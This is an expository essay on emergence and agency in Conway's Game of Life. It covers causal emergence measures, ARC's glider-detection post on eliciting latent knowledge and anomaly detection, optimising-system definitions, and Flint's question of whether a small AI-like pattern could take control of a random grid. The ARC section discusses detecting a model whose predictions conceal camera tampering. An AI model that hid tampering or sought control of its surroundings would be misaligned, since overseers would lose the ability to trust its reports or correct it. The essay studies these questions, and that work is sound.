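If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent in their sense. Suppose the cells are random at every step, except that the number of live cells always stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. No single cell helps to predict whether the later number will be even, but the present number determines it, so Ψ is 1 bit.

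To test this on Life, Rosas and colleagues set up a particle collider on a 15-by-15 grid. They placed up to two objects at random positions, each either a glider or a lightweight spaceship (a larger travelling pattern), and ran the grid for 1,000 steps. V recorded which kinds of object were present, but not where they were. Over 50,000 runs, V at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about V at the end. The 225 cells, taken separately, gave a total of 0.41 bits about it, so Ψ was 0.58. V also gave almost no information about any single later cell. They suggest that the behaviour of the objects may be "causally decoupled" from the cells that make them up.

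The program calculated V by comparing the grid with the known shapes of gliders and spaceships, and with two further categories for still lifes and oscillators, so the method did not find the objects itself. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach, fairly presents the result as confirming intuitions. Rosas and colleagues also prove that one can tell whether a system has any emergent features without first proposing one. The proof does not identify the feature, and the direct calculation is feasible only for small systems.

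A positive Ψ is also easy to get without gliders. Suppose a 15-by-15 grid with joined edges holds either a block or a beehive, with equal chance, at a random position, and V is which of the two it holds. Neither pattern ever changes, so V now gives 1 bit about V later. A single cell gives only about 0.0007 bits, because the position is random and V doesn't depend on it. It gives more than zero because a beehive has six live cells and a block has four. The amounts for all 225 cells add up to 0.15 bits, so Ψ is about 0.85, higher than in the collider.

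If the choice is instead between a block and an empty grid, any one live cell shows that the block is there, so the cells' total rises to 2 bits and Ψ falls to about −1. Rosas and colleagues warn that a negative result is inconclusive, because their formula counts the same information again for every cell that carries it. Even so, it is odd that a test of whether blocks are emergent depends on what might have been there instead.

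### Two sensors and a hidden cause

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from much less information. Christiano founded ARC, which studies how to make AI systems safe. He imagines scientists who know nothing about Life's rule and cannot see the grid. They have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At every step, each sensor reports whether its cell is live.

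Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A at a rate of

```
0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 = 0.0001%
```

The scientists observe a rate of 0.01%, a hundred times higher than expected. They guess that something travels from A to B, and call it a glider without knowing what it looks like. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the 100 steps match a glider's speed of one cell every four steps.

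Next the scientists train a model to generate realistic sensor readings from random numbers. In the example, the model happens to fill a grid with 10% live cells and run Life on it for 1,000 steps. The scientists can now look inside the model to find out why the two sensors, A and B, agree. A first attempt at an explanation treats all cells as independent at every step. It predicts that 5% of cells are live after one step and about 0.75% after two, but it doesn't explain why A and B agree.

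A better explanation adds a chain of events in which the five live cells of a glider appear at the start, nothing gets in the way, and the glider crosses A and then B. ARC puts the chance of the right five cells at 0.004%. This figure is the glider's four stages multiplied by 0.1^5, which leaves out the cells that have to be dead. Also requiring the 17 dead cells of Beer's glider lowers the chance to about 0.0007%, still seven times the rate expected by chance. Gliders that form later in the run would raise it again. So the glider explains much of the excess. The explanation also provides a detector, because whenever B fires 100 steps after A, one can check whether a glider appeared in the model and whether its path was clear.

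Christiano was mainly interested in AI. A company might train a model to predict what its cameras will show, and want to know whether the people on screen are safe or somebody has tampered with the cameras, even though the pictures could be identical. If researchers could identify why the model usually predicts pictures of safe people, they could check whether it predicted a new picture for the same reason. ARC calls the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, and planned to treat a new case as suspicious if some explanation covers nearly all the training data but not that case.

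The post describes two difficulties. The explanation starts with gliders that appear by chance in the starting grid, so if a glider gun forms and fires gliders past both sensors, the detector would flag them as anomalies even though they are real gliders. ARC suggested looking for the latest event that caused both A and B to fire, which would be the glider's passage rather than its origin, but was unsure whether this would work. The second difficulty is that any new case has some rare feature, so one can always split an explanation into "gliders when this feature is present" and "gliders when it is absent". The "absent" explanation covers nearly all the training data but not the new case, so every new case would look suspicious.

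The results fell well short of the hope. ARC continued the idea as mechanistic anomaly detection and added a second aim, estimating the probability of AI behaviour too rare to turn up in testing. Its first method for such estimates did worse on language models than importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. A mathematical result covered only a toy setting. Neither is a detector like the one in the post. The glider example is also easier than the real problem in one respect, because its model contains everything that makes A and B agree. If two rare features of the requests people send to a chatbot tend to occur together, the reason may lie entirely with the people rather than in the model.

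Which individuals the method finds depends entirely on which coincidence the scientists ask about. If they ask why A tends to be live when it was live 100 steps earlier, the main answer will be ash, and the method will detect blocks. Nothing in the procedure favours things that act. But it does not require anyone to know a glider's shape in advance, and it could in principle distinguish a real glider from two unrelated events that look the same to the sensors.

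### From individuals to actions

Biehl always regarded finding individuals as only the first stage. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) turn to the next. They assume that the space-time patterns that count as entities have already been identified, whether by Beer's criterion, Biehl's own or another, and define what it means for one of these entities to perceive and act.

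Perception is the easier half to define. Biehl and Polani group an entity's possible surroundings by their effect on its future, and each group is one perception. They say this closely follows Beer's account of what a glider can respond to, extended to systems that involve chance.

Action is harder because the rule fixes everything that happens, so no entity can change what would have happened anyway. Biehl and Polani look instead for events that could not be predicted from the entity's surroundings. An entity acts at a given step if another entity could have occupied exactly the same cells, in the same surroundings, and then done something different. Because the surroundings are identical in both cases, they can't be used to predict which will happen.

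Gliders on an empty grid meet this condition. These two have the same 22 cells, counting the dead border, though they differ in the state of two of them:

```
heading down        heading up
and to the right    and to the right
# . #               # # #
. # #               . . #
. # .               . # .
```

Both gliders can be surrounded by the same empty space and still differ at the next step. By the definition, a glider in empty space therefore acts simply by continuing as usual. If blocks and gliders are the only entities, a block with its border does not act, because nothing else in the set fits those 16 cells. The definition therefore separates the glider from the block, but for a reason that has little to do with agency.

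Biehl and Polani mention a stricter version, in which the two entities must also have shared the same cells and surroundings for some time beforehand. That rules out this pair, since on an empty grid the two gliders would have occupied different cells one step earlier. Even the strict version does not require an action to serve a purpose, and they accept that a purely random event could count as an action. They leave such cases to be excluded by the choice of entities or by a later definition of goal-directedness. In 2017 they had no formal definition of a goal.

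## Eaters, glider guns and Turing machines as optimising systems

Biehl and Polani still needed a definition of a goal. AI alignment researchers also need one, because they worry about machines that pursue the wrong goals. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimising system by where it tends to end up, without mentioning minds or intentions. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Krakovna and Kumar formalised part of this definition for patterns in Life. They class an eater as an optimising system, but not a glider.

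### Ending up in the same place

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a similar change.

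Flint counts everything involved as part of the optimising system, including whatever is being changed, rather than looking for a part that does the optimising, because often there isn't one. For example, a tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, though no single part of the tree directs this growth.

A ball in a valley also qualifies as an optimising system, but a satellite does not, because it stays in its new orbit if something pushes it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back water that is already outside, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

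Flint measures such systems partly by their robustness, meaning the variety and size of the disturbances they can withstand. A robot that pushes a ball downhill can get it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone. They are also easier to break, because changing one bit of the robot's memory might disable it. A different small change might make the robot push the ball uphill instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can make it optimise for something else.

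### Placing a pattern in different surroundings

A single run of Life cannot show what a pattern would have done if something had disturbed it. Krakovna and Kumar therefore compare runs that start from different grids. They build each starting grid from a pattern *p*, the candidate agent, and a context *c*, which is another grid. A mask *m* marks the cells that come from *p*:

```
c_m(p)(i,j) = p(i,j)   if m(i,j) is true
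              c(i,j)   otherwise
```

By default the mask covers the live cells of *p* and every cell that touches one. For a glider, these are the same 22 cells that Beer counts as the glider. The mask only helps to build the starting grid, so nobody has to track which cells belong to the agent later.

A target *P* is a set of whole grids, and *C* is a set of contexts. With the default mask, the main definitions are:

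```
p is robust for P within C:
    for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) reaches a grid in P

basin of attraction of p and P:
    the largest C within which p is robust for P

p is retargetable for a set of targets G:
    there is some C such that, for every P_i in G,
    a small change turns p into a p_i that is robust for P_i within C
```

Disturbances come from the context, which can contain, for example, a glider that will hit *p* after a thousand steps. An experimenter flipping cells could cause some disturbances that no context could, because some grids have no predecessor and so cannot arise within Life. Every run also starts with *p* intact, so the definition does not directly test whether *p* can recover from missing cells.

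### An eater and a glider

Here an eater, the seven cells at the lower right, meets a glider heading down and to the right:

```
start              step 1             step 2             step 3
. . # . . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . # . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
# . # . . . . .    . . # # . . . .    . . . # . . . .    . . # . . . . .
. # # . . . . .    . # # # . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
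. . . . # # . .    . . . # # # . .    . . . . . # . .    . . . . # # . .
. . . . # . # .    . . . . # . # .    . . . # # . # .    . . . . # . # .
. . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .
. . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #
```

After two steps the eater has lost its corner cell and gained a live cell beside it. After three steps it has its original shape again, and the last stray cell dies at the fourth. If the only member of *P* is the grid that is empty except for this eater, the eater is robust for *P* within the set of contexts that contain one glider anywhere further back on the same path.

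The glider's path has to be exactly right. If the glider travels one column further to the right, the collision destroys both the glider and the eater, and the grid is empty six steps after they first interact.

Krakovna and Kumar match patterns in Life with Flint's physical examples:

| Pattern in Life | Physical counterpart | Does it optimise? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The cap on a bottle | No |
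| Glider | An orbiting satellite | No |
| Eater | A ball rolling down into a valley | Yes |
| "Mobile eater" that looks for patterns to consume (hypothetical) | The same ball, helped by a robot | Yes |

They reject the block because it does little more than exist and is easy to destroy. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) counts the single-cell changes that turn common patterns into something else. A block has 28 such changes, all of which add a live cell, either at any of the 12 cells touching the block or at 16 of the 20 cells just beyond those. A glider has 32 on average.

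They reject the glider as an optimising system because it does not return to its old course after something deflects it. In the earlier example, four extra cells sent a glider back the way it came, and it never turned round again.

Gliders and eaters rank in the opposite order when people study them as individuals. Under Beer's strict rule, a glider that turns back survives, but an eater stops existing the first time it eats something. Flint's definition allows any amount of disruption as long as the system returns to its target.

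The result also depends on which differences we ignore when defining the target. When Krakovna and Kumar describe an undisturbed glider as robust for its own future shapes, they ignore its position but not its heading. If they ignored heading as well, the reversed glider would have reached its target. The definitions give no reason to prefer either choice. Work on other automata often makes the more lenient choice. For example, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) scores a pattern's robustness by how often it survives disturbances, regardless of which way it moves afterwards.

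### The empty grid and the missing measure of size

Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty grid as an optimising system too, because a few scattered live cells added to it die and leave it empty again. After publishing, they realised that the same argument works for every finite pattern. For example, a single live cell placed far from a block dies in one step, leaving only the block. The cell could start in infinitely many places with the same result, so the block has a large basin and a small target. They corrected the post and remarked that a criterion met by every finite pattern is not very interesting.

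One reader replied that the block and the stray cell are two independent systems, since the cell dies before either can affect the other. This suggests fixing the problem by running each context again without the pattern to see whether the outcome changes. The stray cell dies with or without the block, but without the eater the glider would keep moving forever.

The repair removes the trivial cases but lets in odd ones. A block in the right place destroys a glider and disappears with it, so the block is robust for the empty grid, and without it the grid would not have become empty. The same is true of the eater that the glider hits one column off. It would be strange to call either an optimiser of its own destruction. The general difficulty is that one can always name whatever happened as the target, which the wiki page *Defining optimization* lists among the hard cases for any definition.

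Flint's definition is supposed to exclude such cases by requiring a small target and a broad basin, but Krakovna and Kumar found no satisfactory measure of size. They considered several:

- **Counting grids.** The eater's set of contexts is infinite, because the glider can start at any distance. So is the set of contexts with one stray cell far from a block, so counting cannot rank the eater above the block.
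- **Counting live cells, or measuring the box around them.** This gives the size of a single grid, and someone still has to decide how to combine the sizes of all the grids in a set.
- **Length of the shortest description.** This makes "the eater alone" a small target, as it should be. But the set of all possible grids has a very short description too, although it is the largest set there is.

A reader suggested treating every grid as equally likely and using the logarithm of the number of grids, as physicists do with entropy. But an infinite random grid has zero probability of containing only finitely many live cells, so the eater's target and its contexts would both have probability zero. A different weighting of grids could avoid this, but someone would have to choose it. *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* raises the same problem for entropy in general.

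### Changing the target

Krakovna and Kumar illustrate retargetability with a glider gun in the middle of the grid. Each of the four targets is the set of grids that have a glider in a particular quadrant. Rotating the gun makes it fire into a different quadrant. This change is small when measured by the length of the instruction "rotate by 90 degrees", but large when measured by the number of cells affected, because nearly all of the 36 live cells in Gosper's gun have to move.

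Their other example is a Turing machine built in Life that computes a function *f*. For each input *x*, the target is the set of grids in which the output tape shows *f*(*x*). If *f* squares its input, changing the input from 3 to 4 changes the target from grids showing 9 to grids showing 16. This is a small change by every measure they considered.

In both examples, the contexts contain only still lifes that are out of the way. Nothing disturbs the gun or the machine, so they are hardly more robust than a block with a stray cell in the distance. Flint's robot, by contrast, can still get the ball past obstacles after someone changes its goal. Changing a calculator's input also seems a poor example of giving it a new goal, since one could equally say that the machine has a single goal throughout, to compute *f*.

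The Turing machine illustrates a possible conflict between robustness and retargetability. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in its surroundings might make that change. A glider that hits the input tape might turn the 3 into a 4, and the machine would then work towards 16. Krakovna and Kumar therefore suggest that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable, but they leave open how far the two conflict.

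The conflict arises only in contexts that can reach the part that sets the target. Someone with the key can easily reset a locked thermostat, but knocks and draughts don't change its setting. Such protection is difficult in Life because most patterns fall apart when anything touches them. A reader of the post described an eater that can absorb gliders on four neighbouring paths, and sketched a pattern that might absorb any single glider by rebuilding its outer wall after each hit. It would recover so slowly that two gliders a million steps apart could still destroy it. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also note that it is an open problem whether any pattern can recover from every possible change to a single cell.

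### Whether an eater has a goal

The eater returns to a stable state, but only in a very limited way. A glider on that path can start ten cells away or a million, but its own movement always brings it to the eater in exactly the position drawn above, so the eater goes through the same collision each time. A ball in a valley does more, since it rolls west from the eastern slope and east from the western one.

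Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, also explains goals through attractors, which are states that a system settles into from many starting points. But he accepts only attractors of systems far from equilibrium, which need a supply of energy to keep going. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, report that he does this because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't seem goal-directed. They object that his restriction rules out any system without an obvious energy variable, however rich its behaviour. It would rule out everything in Life. That dismisses the eater too quickly, because the problem with the eater is that it does so little.

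Other writers require agents to have abilities that an eater clearly lacks. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor without being an agent, because an agent must also adjust to events that have not happened yet. An eater changes only once the glider has arrived. One reviewer of Flint's essay argued that agents must learn, so that they can steer towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of many possible worlds they are in.

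Flint could accept all this. He says that optimising systems are a larger class than goal-directed agents, and he counts trees as optimising systems but not as goal-directed agents. The definition captures something true of an eater, but Krakovna and Kumar wanted to understand agency because they consider it a main source of danger from AI, and the class of optimising systems is too broad for that purpose.

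Some researchers doubt that any definition could do better. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal, so a further principle has to determine which descriptions are meaningful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In Life, the rule determines whether *p* is robust once *p*, *P* and *C* are fixed, so the disagreement is about the choice of *P*, which lacks a justification. Dennett's test of predictive success gives no reason to ascribe a goal to the eater, because "it wants to be alone" predicts nothing beyond what the drawing of the collision already shows.

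The hypothetical mobile eater would be a better candidate, because it would have to behave differently depending on where the other patterns were. Krakovna and Kumar ask whether some sets of contexts are so varied that a pattern could be robust within them only if it did something like perceiving. A theorem showing that such sets exist would connect their definition to agency, but they did not have one.

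## Whether a small pattern could take control of a random grid

The mobile eater that Krakovna and Kumar imagined would only have to deal with nearby patterns. Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked whether a small pattern could determine what a huge grid would eventually look like. He suspected that only an artificial intelligence could do this.

### The control question

The grid has 10^30 rows and 10^30 columns. A designer chooses the state of every cell in a 10^20 by 10^20 square in the top left corner, without seeing the other cells, which start in random states. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps. The control question is whether any pattern in the corner can achieve this.

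```
cells in the corner:    10^20 × 10^20  =  10^40
cells in the grid:      10^30 × 10^30  =  10^60
share of the corner:    10^40 / 10^60  =  10^-20
```

The time limit of 10^60 steps is far longer than the 4 × 10^30 or so that a glider needs to cross the grid from corner to corner. But it allows only one step per cell, so a machine that dealt with the cells one at a time could not finish, and a successful pattern would have to work in many places at once. The pattern also couldn't wall off its own corner and draw a face there, because the target covers the whole grid.

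As first worded, the question has an uninteresting answer. Richard Kennaway, a reader, pointed out that the random part might be empty except for a copy of the designer's corner, rotated 180 degrees, in the diagonally opposite corner. Life's rule treats all directions alike, so the grid would keep this symmetry forever and could never become a smiley face, which lacks it. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, added that the random part might contain a similar pattern built to draw a frowning face, in which case at least one of the two would fail. Flint therefore changed the question to ask for a pattern that succeeds in at least 99% of random surroundings. An appendix to the same post gives 1%, a much weaker requirement, but either threshold allows the pattern to fail in Kennaway's case, which is one of 2^(10^60 − 10^40) possible arrangements.

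The target must also allow for some error. Some grids have no predecessor, so no corner could produce them. For any given surroundings, there are only 2^(10^40) possible corners, each leading to one final grid, so nearly all of the 2^(10^60) conceivable final grids are unreachable. Flint requires only that the final grid closely resemble a picture with a short description, such as a smiley face.

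One way to succeed would be to build an AI in the corner of the grid. It would gather information through sensors, form hypotheses about its surroundings and act to produce the picture. Life is Turing-complete, so it could in principle run the AI's program. Giving the AI a body is harder. Most machines in Life break if a single cell flips, and a large machine can generally move only by rebuilding itself somewhere else. The AI's body would have to rebuild itself while sensing, computing and being hit by gliders.

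This led Flint to what he calls the AI hypothesis, that any pattern which comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like". He counts only patterns that could arrange the region into any simple shape, because an exploding star also affects a region much larger than itself. He also suggests using the hypothesis to define an AI as a pattern that starts small and largely determines the eventual shape of a much larger region. Usual measures of intelligence compare what an agent observes with what it does, but a pattern on a grid has no labelled inputs or outputs. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter, liked it because it forces people to think about where the inputs and outputs come from.

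Chairs and glider guns don't tend to reshape everything around them. Flint thinks that if some patterns do, this is a basic fact about the underlying physics, like the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. In a later review of *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, he called this the main point of the post.

### What Life engineers can build

If the rest of the grid were empty, the task would mainly require time. A universal constructor, a machine that reads a program and builds the pattern it describes, could build the picture piece by piece. Conway worked out a proof that Life allows such machines soon after Gosper found the glider gun, but he published only an outline, in 1982. "Universal" here means able to build anything that colliding gliders can build, which includes most but not all of the patterns people want.

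The usual method is the slow salvo, a series of gliders that travel in the same direction towards a simple target such as a block. Each glider changes the target a little, and the debris settles before the next one arrives. The right series can turn a block into a complicated machine.

Paul Chapman and Dave Greene built a working prototype. Chapman (2004), in *A Prototype Programmable Universal Constructor for Conway's Life*, describes how it operates:

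1. The program is a row of still lifes, in which a boat (a still life of five cells) means 1 and a block means 0.
2. Every 850 steps, one part of the machine fires gliders that read the next symbol and move the reading position along.
3. A decoder turns the symbols into five kinds of instruction, one of which shuts the machine down.
4. The other instructions make a third part fire gliders at two distant blocks, the "elbow" and the "hand". Construction happens at the hand.

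The demonstration program turned a block into an eater and shut the machine down after 122,221 steps. The whole pattern was 4,235 cells wide and 2,765 cells high. Chapman and Greene claimed universality only tentatively, because they still lacked recipes for building some things, such as eaters close together. The machine also could not copy itself, because it had no way to duplicate its own program. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014) reports that nobody ever programmed the original version to build anything else.

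Later patterns did much more. In 2010 Andrew Wade published Gemini, a spaceship that travels by building a new copy of itself. Other engineers later reduced Gemini's two construction arms to one, and in 2015 Simon Ekström showed that a stream of gliders on a single lane, at least 90 steps apart, is enough for universal construction. Oscar Cunningham's Hydra (2017) keeps adding new construction sites at the corners of a growing spiral. Adam Goucher's 0E0P metacell is a giant cell made of Life cells that builds complete copies of itself in the empty space beside it. It is so large that Golly, the standard program for running Life, cannot run it through a full cycle in a reasonable time.

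Engineers have also found out how little they need to start with. In November 2022 they finished a method that can make any glider-constructible pattern from 16 gliders on an empty grid, soon reduced to 15, and leave nothing else behind. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains how so few gliders can specify so many patterns. The program is stored in a distance. Some of the gliders collide to make a simple machine, and others make a faraway object that travels towards it. A signal bounces back and forth between the two. Each round trip is about half as long as the one before, and the machine reads one bit from whether the distance is odd or even. With a distance of 13 units, it goes like this:

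```
13 is odd:    read 1, round down to 12, halve to 6
 6 is even:   read 0, halve to 3
 3 is odd:    read 1, round down to 2, halve to 1
 1 is odd:    read 1
```

The four bits read backwards are 1101, which is 13 in binary. A larger distance can encode a longer program. The real machine uses about 1,200,000 bits just to build itself a better construction arm, so the distance has to be around 2^1,200,000 cells, which has about 361,000 digits. That is far too long for a grid 10^30 cells across, but the designer of Flint's corner can write the program directly into the corner instead.

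The 15-glider machine removes all of the enormous amount of debris it makes, but this doesn't show that cleaning up is a solved problem in general, because the debris is mostly in regular trails. The engineers knew in advance what those trails would contain, so they could design spaceships that delete the debris as they fly along it. The newest feats also depend on an otherwise empty grid. *1D Conway's Life glider found, 3.7B cells long* (nooks, 2025) drew attention in December to a single line of cells that spreads out over the plane and, after 133,076,755,768 steps, collapses into the same line two cells further along. A single stray block in the wrong place would probably prevent this.

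### What the random part turns into

The random part of the grid soon settles into ash. Shintyakov (2008) found in *Ash* that about 2.8% of its cells are live, almost regardless of how many were live at the start. A box the size of Chapman and Greene's constructor would therefore contain roughly 328,000 live cells of ash, in an arrangement the constructor's designer could not have known.

Cunningham, who also commented on Flint's post, did not expect rival AIs to appear in the random part. He estimated the size of the largest pattern likely to arise there by chance. Suppose a pattern has *n* cells, live and dead, and each cell of the grid has a one-half chance of starting live. The chance that a given spot holds the pattern is then 1 in 2^*n*, and a grid of area *A* has about *A* spots.

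```
expected copies = A / 2^n,  which is at least 1 if n is at most log2(A)

A = 10^120:   log2(A) = 120 × 3.3219 = 398.6
A = 10^60:    log2(A) =  60 × 3.3219 = 199.3
```

Cunningham used an area of 10^120 cells and concluded that the grid should contain any given pattern of up to about 398 cells, or a box of roughly 20 by 20. He seems to have assumed that the grid's sides are 10^60 cells long, but in the post they are 10^30. That gives an area of 10^60 cells and patterns of only about 199 cells, or a box of about 14 by 14. Both boxes are much too small for a computer. A grid would need about 2^11,700,000 cells to contain Chapman and Greene's constructor by chance. These estimates are for the starting grid. Larger structures can form later as the chaos evolves, but there is no reason to expect an AI among them.

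Small patterns can still endanger a cleaning machine. Cunningham noted that most glider guns that form by chance set off chaos that destroys them. The rest fire gliders that travel until something absorbs them. If the machine removes the absorber, the stream of gliders continues towards the machine.

On an infinite random grid, every finite pattern occurs somewhere, including every possible replicator. The blogger mmcirvin reports an argument by Gosper that replicators able to survive in random surroundings are possible. A large enough grid would then contain some from the start, and because they multiply, they would eventually take over. mmcirvin doubts that any replicator could survive being constantly hit by gliders from its surroundings. The argument only works if such a replicator is possible, so logic alone can't settle the question. *Rethinking Self-Replication* (2025) traced the ancestry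 of patterns under a different rule, called Outlier, and showed that self-replicators appear there without a designer. In Life, people designed all the known replicators.

Nearly empty grids offer better prospects. By 1992 Rich Schroeppel and others had worked out what probably happens on an infinite grid where each cell has only a tiny chance of starting live. Blocks and blinkers come first, because they need just three live cells near each other. Gliders need five, so they are much rarer, but they travel until they hit something, and some of these collisions release several more gliders. Schroeppel showed that chains of such collisions would eventually produce slow salvos of any length, and conjectured that one of these salvos would amount to a replicator. Nick Gotts took the idea further in the late 1990s, and an early result was a recipe of 53 gliders for a moving pattern that lays a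 trail of blocks forever. Complicated patterns might therefore build up step by step from simple ones on a sparse grid, where they have empty space to grow into that Flint's initially dense grid lacks.

### Attempts to clear the ash

Enthusiasts were working on ash years before Flint's post. The forum thread *Life inside the game of life* began after a member called itaibn saw a glider gun clear a path through the chaos around it by firing gliders. To test whether this was luck, itaibn filled a long diagonal strip with random cells, let it settle, and then released gliders at regular intervals from a fixed spot.

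| Gliders sent in | Result |
|---|---|
| One lane, a glider every 1,000 steps | Seemed to cut a path |
| One lane, every 200 steps | Seemed to cut a path, at about 20 gliders per diagonal cell |
| One lane, every 100 or every 30 steps | Seemed not to |
| One lane, an odd number of steps apart | Probably not, though some streams advanced a few thousand cells before losing ground |
| Two neighbouring lanes, 1,000 gliders on each in turn | Seemed to cut a wider path, but itaibn withdrew this in January 2015 after more tests |

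Some paths reached 10,000 cells, about the length of the strip in itaibn's posted script. At 20 gliders per cell and 200 steps per glider, a path that long takes 200,000 gliders and 40 million steps. A path across the whole of Flint's grid would take about 4 × 10^33 steps, so there would be ample time. But the experiments were informal. The end of a path could move hundreds of cells forwards or backwards by chance, and itaibn did no statistical tests.

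Waiting longer does not help if something absorbs the gliders. An eater in the right position permanently stops a single-lane stream. Using published counts of ash objects, itaibn calculated that a stream could clear 2.6 million cells before reaching an eater, but later called this a vast overestimate because blockages turned up so often. The worst obstacle was the beacon, a common period-2 oscillator that can absorb a glider stream of any fixed period. Gliders sent at irregular intervals should destroy it.

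Even a perfect path is only as wide as the gliders that made it, which is too narrow for a machine. Cunningham tried firing gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would on average destroy more ash than it made. The collisions made more than they destroyed, and a stalagmite of ash grew back towards the source. Another reader had seen the same happen with glider guns. A single lane is probably easier to clear because its gliders can leave debris beside the path, while gliders on twenty lanes have to get rid of it.

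Greene had described a more careful method in a January 2009 reply to Shintyakov. From behind a shield of blocks, the machine would test the nearby space one cell at a time, using a small reaction meant to destroy the most common objects. If the cell was clear, a glider would come back as a signal. If none did, the reaction must have hit something it could not handle, and the machine would start again from the first cell. An advanced version could switch to another reaction if the same test kept failing.

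Greene acknowledged that the central part was speculation. Nobody had a reaction that would cleanly destroy blocks, boats, beehives and blinkers in every position and orientation. If a typical failure left more debris than the machine had already cleared, the machine would never make progress. Some arrangements of ash would also trigger a false "all clear" signal, and the machine would then start building on top of the ash. By the estimate above, any such arrangement of up to about 199 cells should occur somewhere in Flint's starting grid, though it would still have to survive the early chaos. So no cleaner could count on avoiding every failure, and the design would have to recover from some.

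In *Life inside the game of life*, Greene pointed out that a replicator with such a cleaner would not need to be very reliable. If it failed less than half the time, the number of copies would still grow on average. That might be enough for them to spread across the grid, but to form a smiley face they would also have to coordinate, clear away their own wreckage and stop.

A reader of the Alignment Newsletter thought the problem could not be solved. In Life, a machine can inspect something only by sending a pattern at it. Hitting ash this way disturbs it, usually makes it grow, and sends gliders back at the machine. By the time the machine has identified an object, the object has changed. This is a strong argument against identifying each piece of ash before choosing how to remove it, but a weaker one against using a reaction that destroys most common objects without identifying them. Such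 a reaction is at least conceivable, since engineers often make unwanted debris vanish in Life, according to a comment on *self replicator caught on video* (2019).

Greene reported that experiments up to October 2021, within months of Flint's post, had made a workable cleaning mechanism seem much more likely than a year earlier. He did not expect it to be foolproof, but thought it might be good enough for a very slow smiley-face constructor to succeed more than 99% of the time. Enthusiasts were still looking in the summer of 2026, when a post in the thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* described a reaction that a member called PK22 had found while searching for groups of spaceships that clear ash. In this reaction, a block absorbs two spaceships of different sizes and survives. Members used it to build several new oscillators, but it makes that pair of ships less promising for clearing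 ash, because ash is full of blocks. The question remains open, since nobody has built a small pattern that can take control of a random grid or proved that none exists.

### How much intelligence the task needs

In a comment on Flint's post, itaibn argued that if somebody finds a way to clear ash, the result need not be an AI. Ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a routine that clears one part of the grid should clear the rest. Finding the routine might take great ingenuity, but the designer could then build it into the corner pattern as a fixed procedure, much as engineers design a rocket to hit a target. itaibn distinguished outer intelligence, the ingenuity needed to make a thing, from inner intelligence, the thing's own ability to cope with new situations. The AI hypothesis is about inner intelligence, but the difficulty of the control question mostly suggests a need for outer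 intelligence.

Another reader, Gurkenglas, sketched such a routine, which depends on finding a wall that nothing on the other side can break through. The machine would shelter behind the wall for 10^40 steps while the chaos settled, then send out ships to stir up the remaining ash with gliders, and repeat this 10^10 times. That takes 10^50 steps, well within the limit. By then only a few simple kinds of object should be left, and the machine would have a standard way of dismantling each. Gurkenglas compared this to the programmed opponents in a computer game. Cunningham replied that the ships would have to sense what they were about to dismantle, and that a sensor that hit something unexpected would create more chaos.

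Flint replied to itaibn that matter and energy are also spread roughly evenly through our universe, yet a small device that eventually rearranged the universe would seem to need something like an AI. He asked which difference between the two worlds would let an unintelligent pattern do the equivalent in Life. He added that he cares about intelligence only because it can steer the future, and that he would rather study simpler machines if they could do that too.

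itaibn answered that the universe is uniform only at the largest scales. Below those are stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with that variety. Settled ash has small random objects and a uniform whole, with very little in between. This seems right, and it weakens the AI hypothesis considerably as a claim about Life. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, made a related point, that an AI would be something that could reach the goal while also having to learn the rule or the patterns in the starting grid. Flint's designer already knows the rule and how the random cells are distributed, and can put everything that follows from them into the machine.

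Greene's imagined cleaner would use the returning glider as a sensor of sorts, keep a record of which cell it was testing, and have more than one response to failure. This is far more than a glider or an eater has, and in a thin sense the cleaner would perceive and act. But it would go through a fixed list of reactions without forming any hypothesis about what lay ahead. If such a machine drew the smiley face, most people would say that the AI hypothesis was false.

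When the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that many successful strategies in the real world need no intelligence, Flint agreed that trees and bacteria also start small and grow in impact, and saw no difference in kind between them and future AIs. He said he would happily call a robot an AI if it could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium. Ngo objected that this is a very unusual use of the term. It could also make the hypothesis empty, because if having enough influence makes something an AI, then whatever solves the control question is an AI by definition. Flint saw this risk when he considered replacing "AI-like" with "life-like", and remarked that defining "life-like" by outsized physical impact would be circular.

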